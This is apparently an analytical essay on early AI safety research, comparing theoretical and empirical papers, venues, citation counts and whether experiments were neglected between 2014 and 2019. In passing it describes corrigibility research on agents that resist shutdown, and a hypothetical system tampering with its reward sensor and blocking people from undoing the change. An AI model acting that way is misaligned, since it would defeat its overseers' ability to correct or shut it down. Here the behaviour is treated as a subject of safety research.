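The complaint that researchers studied idealized agents is separate from the complaint that they did too few experiments, though critics often combine the two. CHAI's papers show the difference, because either complaint can apply to a paper without the other.

| | Argument or proof carries the claim | Experiment carries the claim, alone or with a proof |
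|---|---|---|
| **Idealized agents** | Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning; The Off-Switch Game | Inverse Reward Design |
| **Machine learning systems** | Concrete Problems in AI Safety; Risks from Learned Optimization | On the Utility of Learning about Humans; Adversarial Policies |

Experimenters used the idealized framing too. Carroll found that most approaches to alignment in 2018 assumed a system that maximizes expected utility and learns from human data. He argued that all the methods in his survey could be treated as versions of the game in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". They include the method in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", an experimental paper that, by Carroll's account, assumes people are close to rational when they compare clips of a system's behaviour.

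If researchers assume that people are nearly rational, and then test their method on a simulated person who is nearly rational, the test can show whether the method works when the assumption holds, but not whether the assumption is true. Part of CHAI's experimental work is open to this objection, including the grid experiment in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". A critic of such assumptions could therefore accept that CHAI did plenty of experiments and still think they tested the wrong thing.

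Experiments with real people can test the assumption itself. *Overcooked* is the clearest example, because it measured what happens when an agent expects too much of its partner. Russell wrote that *Overcooked* and three other papers, one from 2020, had confirmed that real people are more complex than simple models allow, but that progress was still possible.

A count of theoretical papers therefore tests only the complaint about missing experiments. Testing the complaint about idealized agents requires the second code, which records the kind of system a paper is about. Of the 18 papers Russell selected, only the five theoretical ones are fully open to both complaints. These are the two in the table, Critch's proof about programs that cooperate, a paper on sharing control of an AI system between people with different beliefs, and one that unifies several methods of learning rewards.

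## Comparing publication venues and citations

A count of papers doesn't show who read them. Researchers who wanted to change how people built machine learning systems had to publish at machine learning conferences or write work that machine learning researchers would cite. Venues are easy to record, but citations are harder to compare because a few papers receive most of them, and many of those citations date from after 2019.

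### Workshops and main conferences

Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences. Large conferences also host workshops, which are meetings of a day or two on one subject, with lighter review. A new subject often gets a workshop before many of its papers reach the main programme.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design an agent that lets its programmers shut it down without trying to prevent or cause the shutdown. None of the designs they analysed met all their requirements. They presented the paper in January 2015 at an AI and ethics workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

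In June 2016 Jacob Steinhardt held a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with support from FLI's grant round. Open Philanthropy, which Steinhardt advised, thought the workshop had helped the field grow. Later workshops included one on aligned AI in 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference renamed NeurIPS in 2018, and one on safe machine learning at ICLR in 2019. AAAI hosted its first SafeAI workshop in 2019.

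FLI reported that its grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops by early 2017, more than two for each of the 37 projects. The figure includes events that grantees only attended, so it's a poor measure of how many workshops were about safety.

Government funders also showed some interest. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell pressed for language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. A call with such language could have reached academics who had never attended a safety workshop.

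The main conferences changed more slowly. By the count described earlier, only nine papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 were about AI safety.

### Twelve papers and where they appeared

The twelve papers below illustrate how the comparison works. Six are theoretical and six are empirical, classified by the rule about evidence. They are well-known papers, not a random sample.

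In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used or predicted. A follow-up to the paper on human preferences added human demonstrations to people's comparisons of clips. ML Anthology's list of Jan Leike's conference papers places it at NeurIPS 2018.

| Paper | First public | Months to December 2019 | Venue |
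|---|---|---|---|
| **Theoretical** | | | |
| Corrigibility | October 2014 | 62 | AAAI workshop, 2015 |
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | June 2016 | 42 | Preprint |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | June 2016 | 42 | Main conference (UAI 2016) |
| Logical Induction | September 2016 | 39 | Preprint |
| Functional Decision Theory | October 2017 | 26 | Preprint |
| Risks from Learned Optimization | June 2019 | 6 | Preprint and forum posts |
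| **Empirical** | | | |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | June 2017 | 30 | Main conference (NIPS 2017) |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | November 2017 | 25 | Preprint |
| Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari | November 2018 | 13 | Main conference (NeurIPS 2018) |
| Adversarial Policies | May 2019 | 7 | Main conference (ICLR 2020) |
| Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences | September 2019 | 3 | Preprint |
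| On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination | October 2019 | 2 | Main conference (NeurIPS 2019) |

Four of the six empirical papers appeared at main conferences, compared with one of the six theoretical papers. The theoretical paper appeared at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty.

The venue recorded for a paper can depend on when the coder checks. At the end of 2019, "Adversarial Policies" was still a preprint, and "Cheating Death in Damascus", which MIRI had announced in March 2017, was still awaiting formal publication. A coder who records only the final venue would give both papers a status they didn't have between 2014 and 2019.

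The same research can also appear in two venues. Garrabrant and colleagues posted *Logical Induction* (2016), the long version, as a preprint in September 2016 and were still revising it in December 2020. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared in conference proceedings. Someone who codes only the preprint would miss that MIRI also published the idea formally.

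A paper could reach machine learning researchers even if it was published only as a preprint. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was never published in another form, but it came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford and was about systems that their colleagues were building. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) was also a preprint. Announcing it in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, DeepMind researchers wrote that most technical safety research so far had aimed at theoretical understanding, and they cited *Concrete Problems* as an example of a recent shift towards empirical testing.

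"Concrete Problems" is theoretical by the rule about evidence, so its citations count towards theory, even when researchers cite it to explain why they ran an experiment. These citations are evidence that an argument reached machine learning researchers, but not that agent foundations did. The comparison should therefore include results with and without this paper.

### Getting comparable counts

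The table omits citation counts because nobody seems to have published them for all twelve papers as of the end of 2019. Counts taken from different pages on different days would be misleading, especially for papers whose citations are growing quickly.

The spreadsheet that Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020 is the closest thing to a dated record of citations. It has Google Scholar counts for nearly every item that can have them. A coder can subtract these from current Google Scholar counts, all looked up on a single day, to estimate the number of citations since 2020. The spreadsheet's counts include a year of citations from after 2019, and it doesn't record when each citation was made.

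That extra year matters most for the newest papers. The paper on human-AI coordination had been public for two months at the end of 2019 and for 14 months by December 2020. Filtering Google Scholar's list of citing works by year gives a figure for the end of 2019. But Google Scholar may date a citing paper by its final publication, which would count some citations made in 2019 preprints under 2020.

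Automatic citation counts need checking too. In a couple of cases, Riedel and Deibel's software mistook one paper for another, and they corrected the count by hand. Short titles like "Corrigibility" make such mistakes more likely. The two versions of "Logical Induction" need a combined list of citing works without duplicates, because adding their totals would double-count any work that cites both.

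The theoretical papers are also older. By December 2019 the six theoretical papers had been public for a combined 217 months, and the six empirical papers for 80. Even if every empirical paper had been cited at twice the monthly rate of every theoretical one, the theoretical papers would have had more citations in total. It is fairer to compare the citations each paper received in its first 24 months. For the newest paper, that period ends in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out and interest in language models surged.

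### Medians and totals

A few papers can account for most of a group's citations, so the total is a poor guide to how often a typical paper is cited. The next table illustrates this with invented citation counts for six theoretical and six empirical papers, all hypothetical.

| | Counts at the end of 2019 | Total | Median | Counts today | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 10, 20, 30, 50, 90, 700 | 900 | 40 | 20, 40, 80, 150, 300, 3,000 | 3,590 | 115 |
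| Empirical | 5, 15, 40, 60, 180, 300 | 600 | 50 | 40, 60, 100, 400, 2,000, 5,000 | 7,600 | 250 |

The median for six papers is the average of the third and fourth citation counts. At the end of 2019, theory leads by total because one theoretical paper has 700 of theory's 900 citations, but experiment leads by median. If that paper stands for "Concrete Problems" and the coder leaves it out, theory's total falls to 200, while its median falls only from 40 to 30.

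Replacing one paper can still change a median of six a lot. If the coder swaps the empirical paper with 5 citations for one with 500, the empirical median rises from 50 to 120 and the total from 600 to 1,095, which puts experiment ahead on both measures. The choice of papers can matter more than the choice between median and total, so the coder should settle on the papers before looking up any citation counts.

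Citation rankings depend on which robustness papers a database includes. In the discussion of Riedel and Deibel's database, Steinhardt wrote that a paper on common image corruptions, which the database omitted, would top the list of the most cited technical safety papers of 2019 "by a wide margin". He also thought that Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan, who worked on robustness to adversarial examples, would be at or near the top in most years if the database included all their safety-relevant work.

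Steinhardt used verification, the attempt to prove that a network will behave within set limits, to show why such work was missing from the database. Two early papers offered promising methods, and many academics built on them. He suspected that the database would have included similar research if a small group at MIRI had done it and few academics had taken it up. Riedel replied that MIRI would probably have stated the connection to advanced AI, which makes a paper easier for a non-expert to classify. But he agreed that the hypothetical MIRI work shouldn't be included if the real papers weren't.

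Steinhardt's objection matters more for citations than for paper counts. Experiments fail Riedel's test if someone would have done them anyway. Most of these experiments are on subjects that many machine learning researchers care about, and they also tend to be the most cited. Riedel and Deibel warned that borderline papers have wider audiences and can dominate the counts. A set chosen from their database will therefore probably understate the reach of empirical safety research.

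### Citations after 2019

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the clearest case of late success. Paper Digest ranks it 15th among NIPS 2017 papers, based on citations in research papers and granted patents (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026). The conference accepted roughly 680 papers, so this puts it in the top 3%. Comparing papers from the same conference and year removes most of the distortion from differences in age and field.

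But the ranking dates from March 2026, and much of the interest arose because companies later used the same approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. The 2017 experiments were on Atari games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), a set of slides for a university course on robot learning, describes the paper's algorithmic contribution as "not significant" but credits the paper with introducing more researchers to a technique that became important with the rise of language models.

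A funder choosing between theory and experiment in 2016 could not have known how often papers would later be cited. Later citations can help readers judge which research turned out to be useful, but they don't show that funders ignored an obvious success. Early citations are closer to what people could see at the time, though even those weren't available when a funder made its decision.

Some theory also gained attention late. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) took up corrigibility at the main UAI conference, eight years after the original workshop. Nayebi (2026) restated and built on the five requirements in "Corrigibility" by Soares and colleagues, again at an AAAI workshop, that January. A cutoff at the end of 2019 excludes these papers too, but it probably excludes more citations of the human preferences paper than of "Corrigibility", because research on language models grew much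 faster than research on shutting down idealized agents.

### Who is citing whom

No published study seems to have measured how often the safety papers of these years cited each other and how often outsiders cited them. Riedel and Deibel charted collaboration between safety organisations, but using shared papers, not citations. Riedel noted that he couldn't tell from a plain citation count whether safety researchers in particular were citing a paper, and that checking this for many papers would take too long.

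Comparing citations is feasible for twelve papers. For each paper, the coder takes every work from before 2020 that cites it, or a random 50 if there are more, and records whether each citing work falls within the narrow boundary of AI safety and whether it is about machine learning. With 50 citing works, 60% of them from outside AI safety, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. A sample of this size can distinguish a paper cited mostly within AI safety from one cited mostly outside it, but it cannot detect small differences.

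The second label matters because an outsider may not be a machine learning researcher. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), for instance, compares MIRI's decision theory with its two main rivals and is filed under theoretical economics. It shows that someone in another discipline knew of the theory, but not that the people training neural networks did.

Fields also differ in size and in how much they cite. There are far fewer decision theorists than machine learning researchers, so even a successful decision theory paper will usually have fewer citations. One correction is to divide a paper's citation count by the typical count for its field and year. As an invented example, suppose a philosophy paper has 40 citations where 5 is typical, and a machine learning paper has 200 where 50 is typical. The philosophy paper has eight times the typical count, and the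 machine learning paper has four times. This correction is a fair way to compare a paper with its peers, but it can't show how much theory reached machine learning researchers. The raw number of citations from machine learning papers is a better measure of that.

#### Attention without citations

Some of the most detailed responses to MIRI's theory were informal posts rather than formal papers. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is a forum post by an academic decision theorist, who apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper. *On Functional Decision Theory*, on a personal blog, explains the central disagreement using a version of Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A very good predictor has put $1 million in a second box only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000 untouched. The player can see into both boxes. Taking both always gives $1,000 more, but people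 who take only the second box mostly leave with $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded from cases like this that taking one box is rational, but most standard accounts imply that it is not.

Both critics had read the theory closely, but a database that indexes forums and blogs poorly could miss their criticism. If they had published it in journals, it would have raised the paper's citation count just as praise would.

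"Logical Induction" also attracted readers outside the safety field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called it a "major 130-page paper" on a question that his blog's readers kept raising. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on a mathematics blog, introduced it through the rules of thumb that number theorists use to guess how likely an unproved statement is. This attention came from technically able people, but in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which are some distance from experiments on neural networks.

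Influence on machine learning practice can also go uncited. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), published the same day as "Concrete Problems", reported that some of the paper's problems were already being built into OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for testing learning systems. Someone who later used those tasks might cite only Gym, or nothing. To find such influence, a researcher has to check software, workshop programmes and company teams' research agendas, and ask the people who wrote them what they had read.

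## Testing whether empirical work was neglected

Critics who call experiments neglected could have at least four standards in mind, and each needs different evidence.

| What "neglected" means | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Whether the data exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small share of the field's effort | Experiments stay below a share that the critic named in advance | They reach that share | Yes, with wide ranges, for money in 2014–2017 and people from 2016 |
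| A small absolute amount | Few people did relevant experiments, even counting outsiders | Many did, once outsiders count | Fair for the narrow field, rough for the broad one |
| A high value of one more researcher or dollar | An extra experimenter would have achieved more than an extra theorist | An extra theorist would have achieved more | Only in part, since headcounts exist but nobody measured what an extra person would have achieved |
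| Less than the opportunities of the time allowed | Useful experiments were possible, and nobody funded or ran them | Researchers had run the useful ones, or the systems were too weak to teach much | Mostly not |

### A small share or a small amount

Critics rarely say what share experiments should have had. Half is an obvious benchmark, though a young field has no particular reason to split its effort evenly. Whether experiments received less than half depends on the starting year. The next table totals Farquhar's spending figures from each starting year to 2017, the last year he covered, excluding money that his data don't assign to theory or experiment.

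| Starting year | Theory | Experiment | Experiment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $6.53m | $4.95m | 43% |
| 2015 | $5.58m | $4.95m | 47% |
| 2016 | $3.93m | $4.25m | 52% |
| 2017 | $2.09m | $2.60m | 55% |

Experiments received less than half of the money if the count starts in 2014 or 2015, which supports the claim that empirical work was neglected, and more than half if it starts in 2016, which counts against it. The 2016 result is fragile, because experiments' share for 2016–2017 falls to 48% if DeepMind spent $0.40 million in 2016 instead of $1.00 million.

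The best argument that empirical work was neglected is that a single mathematical programme dominated the early field. MIRI had the only technical budget in 2014. A year later, GiveWell found that very few researchers were dedicated to the risks of advanced AI, and that very little of the attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. When GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out Open Philanthropy's case for funding the area in May 2016, he also saw little overlap between the staff of the safety organisations and people with much experience of mainstream AI research. Early dominance could also have lasting effects that don't show up in spending figures, since the first researchers in a field choose its problems and train its recruits.

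Defenders can reply that the field was so small that the split between theorists and experimenters meant little. Just before DeepMind's new hires arrived at the end of 2016, MIRI and the three company teams had about eight theorists and two experimenters, so 20% were experimenters. The new hires raised that to about 36% within weeks. It would be odd to conclude that experiments went from badly neglected to much less neglected between November and January because a few people started new jobs.

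If a few hires could change the balance so much, correcting it earlier should have been cheap, though not for MIRI in 2014, when one researcher at company rates would have cost about a third of its budget. Cost is a weaker excuse from 2015, when Musk's $10 million became available.

Another defence is that mainstream researchers were already studying robustness. ETO's figures imply that the broad field produced about 2,200 articles in 2017. At two articles per researcher, that is 1,100 people, of whom perhaps 1,000 did experiments. Counting them raises the share of researchers doing experiments to 99%. The share would stay above half whichever starting year was used, because even 100 such people in 2014 would have far outnumbered MIRI's researchers.

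How far this defence works depends on the topic. In 2015 Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who were advising GiveWell's staff, suggested five areas for research:

- learning people's values instead of writing them in by hand
- calibration, or how well a system knows when it might be wrong
- making a system's decisions easier to understand
- keeping performance reliable when the context changes
- better user interfaces

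Academics had their own reasons to work on reliability and calibration, because ordinary products need both, but they had less reason to study how a very capable system could learn what people value. Karnofsky thought the culture and institutions of machine learning gave researchers little incentive to engage with risks from advanced AI. There could therefore be plenty of work on robustness and almost none on learning values. A forum post, *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, makes the general point in its title.

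Within the narrow field, it is easy to support the charge that empirical work was neglected if neglect is measured by the absolute amount of money. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses factory farming, with under $100 million a year, as an example of a neglected problem. By Farquhar's figures, safety experiments received far less than that in 2016. Theory did too, so it was also neglected in this sense, and the small amount of money for experiments is not evidence that funders preferred theory.

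### The value of one more researcher

People in effective altruism often use "neglected" in a more technical sense. Open Philanthropy created the original framework for comparing causes, and 80,000 Hours developed a quantitative version with staff at FHI. It divides the good that one more person or dollar would do into three factors:

good done / extra person or $ = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person or $)

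The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases the resources already devoted to a problem. A tenth researcher joining nine others adds 11%, and a hundredth joining 99 adds 1%.

At the end of 2016, MIRI and the three companies had eight theorists and four to five experimenters, counted here as 4.5. One more hire would have increased the number of theorists by 12.5% or the number of experimenters by 22.2%, so experiments were about 1.8 times as neglected as theory. The next table shows how this ratio changes with the unit and the boundary.

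| End of 2016 | Increase in theory | Increase in experiment | More neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more person, four organisations | 12.5% | 22.2% | Experiment, 1.8 times |
| One more person, with half a researcher for each FLI project coded as theory or experiment | 9.1% | 12.5% | Experiment, 1.4 times |
| Another $100,000 a year | 5.4% | 6.1% | Experiment, 1.1 times |
| One more person, counting 1,000 outside experimenters in full | 12.5% | 0.1% | Theory, about 126 times |

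None of the narrow results shows a large difference. On the scale 80,000 Hours uses to score problems, two points represent a factor of ten, so a factor of 1.8 is only half a point.

The last row overstates the outsiders' contribution, because most of them weren't trying to reduce risks from advanced AI. But the ranking still reverses, with theory the more neglected, if each outsider did more than about 0.35% as much for that purpose as a dedicated experimenter. A fuller comparison would also give some credit to outside logicians and decision theorists.

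When 80,000 Hours estimates how neglected a problem is, it usually counts only the people working on it deliberately. It accounts for everyone else's work when estimating solvability, which is much harder to measure. If outsiders have already solved the easiest robustness problems, doubling the number of dedicated experimenters will solve less.

Whether an extra theorist or an extra experimenter was the better hire also depended on solvability. Both worked on the same broad problem, so scale doesn't affect the comparison. Based on the headcounts for the four organisations, an extra experimenter was worth more unless doubling the work on theory would have solved over 1.8 times as much of the problem as doubling the work on experiments. Someone who thought that only agent foundations addressed the hard part could easily have believed that it would, while someone who expected deep learning to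 lead to advanced AI would probably have believed the opposite.

The formula also gives no usable result for 2014, because Farquhar lists no spending on experiments that year and any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours avoids such results by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. But MIRI's $0.95 million is also below that minimum, so theory and experiment would count as equally neglected even though theory had the whole technical budget that year.

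A narrow definition can make almost anything look neglected. Suppose one person was working full time on learning from human feedback. A second person would have added 100%, much more than the 22.2% for experiments in general. Theorists could get the same result by separating decision theory from logical uncertainty. 80,000 Hours warns about this, noting that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because malaria is a particularly promising part of global health.

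Finally, the calculation assumes diminishing returns, because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. This may not be true of a group of four or five. An experimenter with no engineers or colleagues might get little done, so the fifth person could add more than the first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales but isn't sure. Diminishing returns are also a poor assumption if a partial solution to alignment is worth almost nothing, because the last steps then matter as much as the first.

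### What the systems of the time allowed

80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only if other people are ignoring a problem for bad reasons. AI systems in 2014 might have been too limited to teach researchers much about advanced AI, which would have been a good reason to ignore experiments. Even spending nothing on experiments could then have been right, so spending figures can't show whether they were wrongly neglected.

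Karnofsky had given a lot of weight to the argument that early technical work would probably be irrelevant because advanced AI would be built so differently from current systems, but he changed his mind. By May 2016 he thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI that transformed society within 20 years, and the argument was weaker for AI that arrived so soon. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that a substantial amount of work was worth doing immediately, however long advanced AI took. He judged that little dedicated technical work was being done relative to the number of open questions. This is a claim that technical work was neglected, but his list of questions included better theory and formal verification as well as problems suited to experiments.

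One of Karnofsky's examples also shows why experiments might have taught researchers little. DeepMind had trained a system to play Atari games by rewarding it for a high score. A more capable system acting outside a game might discover that it could maximise its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and stopping anyone from undoing the change. Karnofsky noted that this behaviour might not emerge until a system was quite sophisticated. A researcher who watched the Atari system for this behaviour would not have seen it, and might have wrongly concluded that more capable systems would not do it either.

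Steinhardt was more confident about early work. In a 2015 essay that GiveWell quotes, he named five directions in which he thought people could make important progress right away, including learning values and making AI reasoning transparent. But he also hoped for proofs, such as guarantees about when a system can recover people's values from imperfect evidence. Researchers could accept that current systems were relevant without committing to experiments, as the mostly theoretical project that Taylor presented for MIRI also shows.

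GiveWell had a different worry, which also applies to theory. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so people working closer to the time might do the most important research and make early efforts redundant. It still saw a case for starting early, because a mature research field could take years to build.

One way to look for missed opportunities is to compare the date of an experiment with the date its main ingredient became available. The next table gives both dates for four well-known papers.

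| Experiment | Main ingredient | Available | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Small grid environments and simple learning algorithms | Before 2014 | November 2017 | Over 46 months |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | A network that learns Atari games from the screen | December 2013 | June 2017 | 42 months |
| Adversarial Policies | Simulated robots trained to compete | October 2017 | May 2019 | 19 months |
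| Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 | February 2019 | September 2019 | 7 months |

The two long gaps support the critics. Someone could have built much of "AI Safety Gridworlds" in 2014 with little money and a modest computer. The shorter gaps suggest that experimenters were responding much faster by the end of the decade. However, the dates overstate some delays, because learning algorithms became more reliable after 2013 and each gap includes the time needed to do the research. The four papers are also ones people remember. A fair test would include experiments that would have failed, since researchers in 2014 couldn't have known which ones would work.

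FLI's rejected applications might be better evidence, because they record what researchers were willing to do in 2015 if someone paid for it. If reviewers had rated many of the unfunded experimental proposals highly, that would be strong evidence that empirical work was neglected relative to the opportunities available. FLI doesn't appear to have published these proposals, so outsiders can't check.

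### What people thought was under-funded

Most funders who called the area neglected meant AI safety as a whole. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about Open Philanthropy's programme, Dewey (2017) said that neglectedness "still looks really high" because few other funders had entered the field. He wasn't comparing experiments with theory, but his two technical priorities, learning rewards from people and making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, suited machine learning researchers well.

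Some of the gaps people named were unrelated to the choice between theory and experiment. Amodei told GiveWell that governments' use of advanced AI for military planning and strategy might be one of the most understudied serious risks. Karnofsky wanted more institutions working on policy and believed some existing safety organisations could use substantially more money.

Farquhar came closest to the later complaint when he called for more senior researchers to take up "Concrete Problems" in the AI Impacts post. He wanted more diverse approaches, and he also wanted the field to go out of its way to help CHAI and Yoshua Bengio's planned centre recruit. He asked for people more than money, and he did not say that MIRI should have less.

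Others thought theory needed more help. Larks considered MIRI's 2016 turn towards machine learning a possible mistake, because the work lay somewhat outside MIRI's expertise and mainstream researchers were better placed to do it, while almost nobody else would do agent foundations. Larks conceded that mainstream researchers had generally not taken up the machine learning problems either, and that advanced AI might come from just adding enough layers to a neural network, which could make MIRI's approach unworkable. Larks could therefore want MIRI to stick to theory without thinking it more likely to succeed.

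A year later, the expectation about mainstream researchers looked better supported. Larks counted about 95 papers that addressed problems from "Concrete Problems", when the narrow field probably had only about 30 full-time technical researchers. This suggests that outsiders wrote many of the papers. But "Concrete Problems" may not have inspired all of them, and one that Larks discussed mostly extended earlier work on self-driving cars. Larks also worried that papers that made current systems safer without addressing the larger problems would probably speed up the arrival of dangerous AI.

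The blogger Peter (2016), in *The AI Safety Landscape*, had doubts about the money going to newer organisations. Most had not yet explained their strategy well enough to make him optimistic that they would spend it well, and he couldn't tell whether their approaches differed much from existing ones. Meanwhile, donations from MIRI's usual supporters had stagnated. He made a modest donation to MIRI, though he was uncertain how valuable its work was.

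People also disagreed about how much money the field could absorb. FLI's applicants had asked for about $100 million, which suggests that the field could have used far more than it had. But according to Larks's reviews, a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk had trouble hiring, CHAI had enough money for the time being, and the Long-Term Future Fund made one fairly small AI safety grant in 2017 and kept the other 96% of its money. These observations are compatible because asking for a grant is easier than finding someone able to do the work.

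If people were scarcer than money, the formula gives different results for an extra dollar and an extra researcher. Suppose that useful work is proportional to the square root of the product of money and people. Doubling the money alone then increases useful work by only 41%, while doubling both doubles it.

Dewey described a similar difficulty in universities. Professors had to be able to take on students, students had to be interested in the problems, and both needed workshops where they could meet. He thought funding could help directly because academic machine learning already had people with the right skills. Open Philanthropy was planning its fellowship for doctoral students, but a student who began a five-year doctorate in 2018 would not finish until 2023. Even if funders had noticed a shortage of experimenters in 2016 and acted at once, they might not have ended it by 2019.
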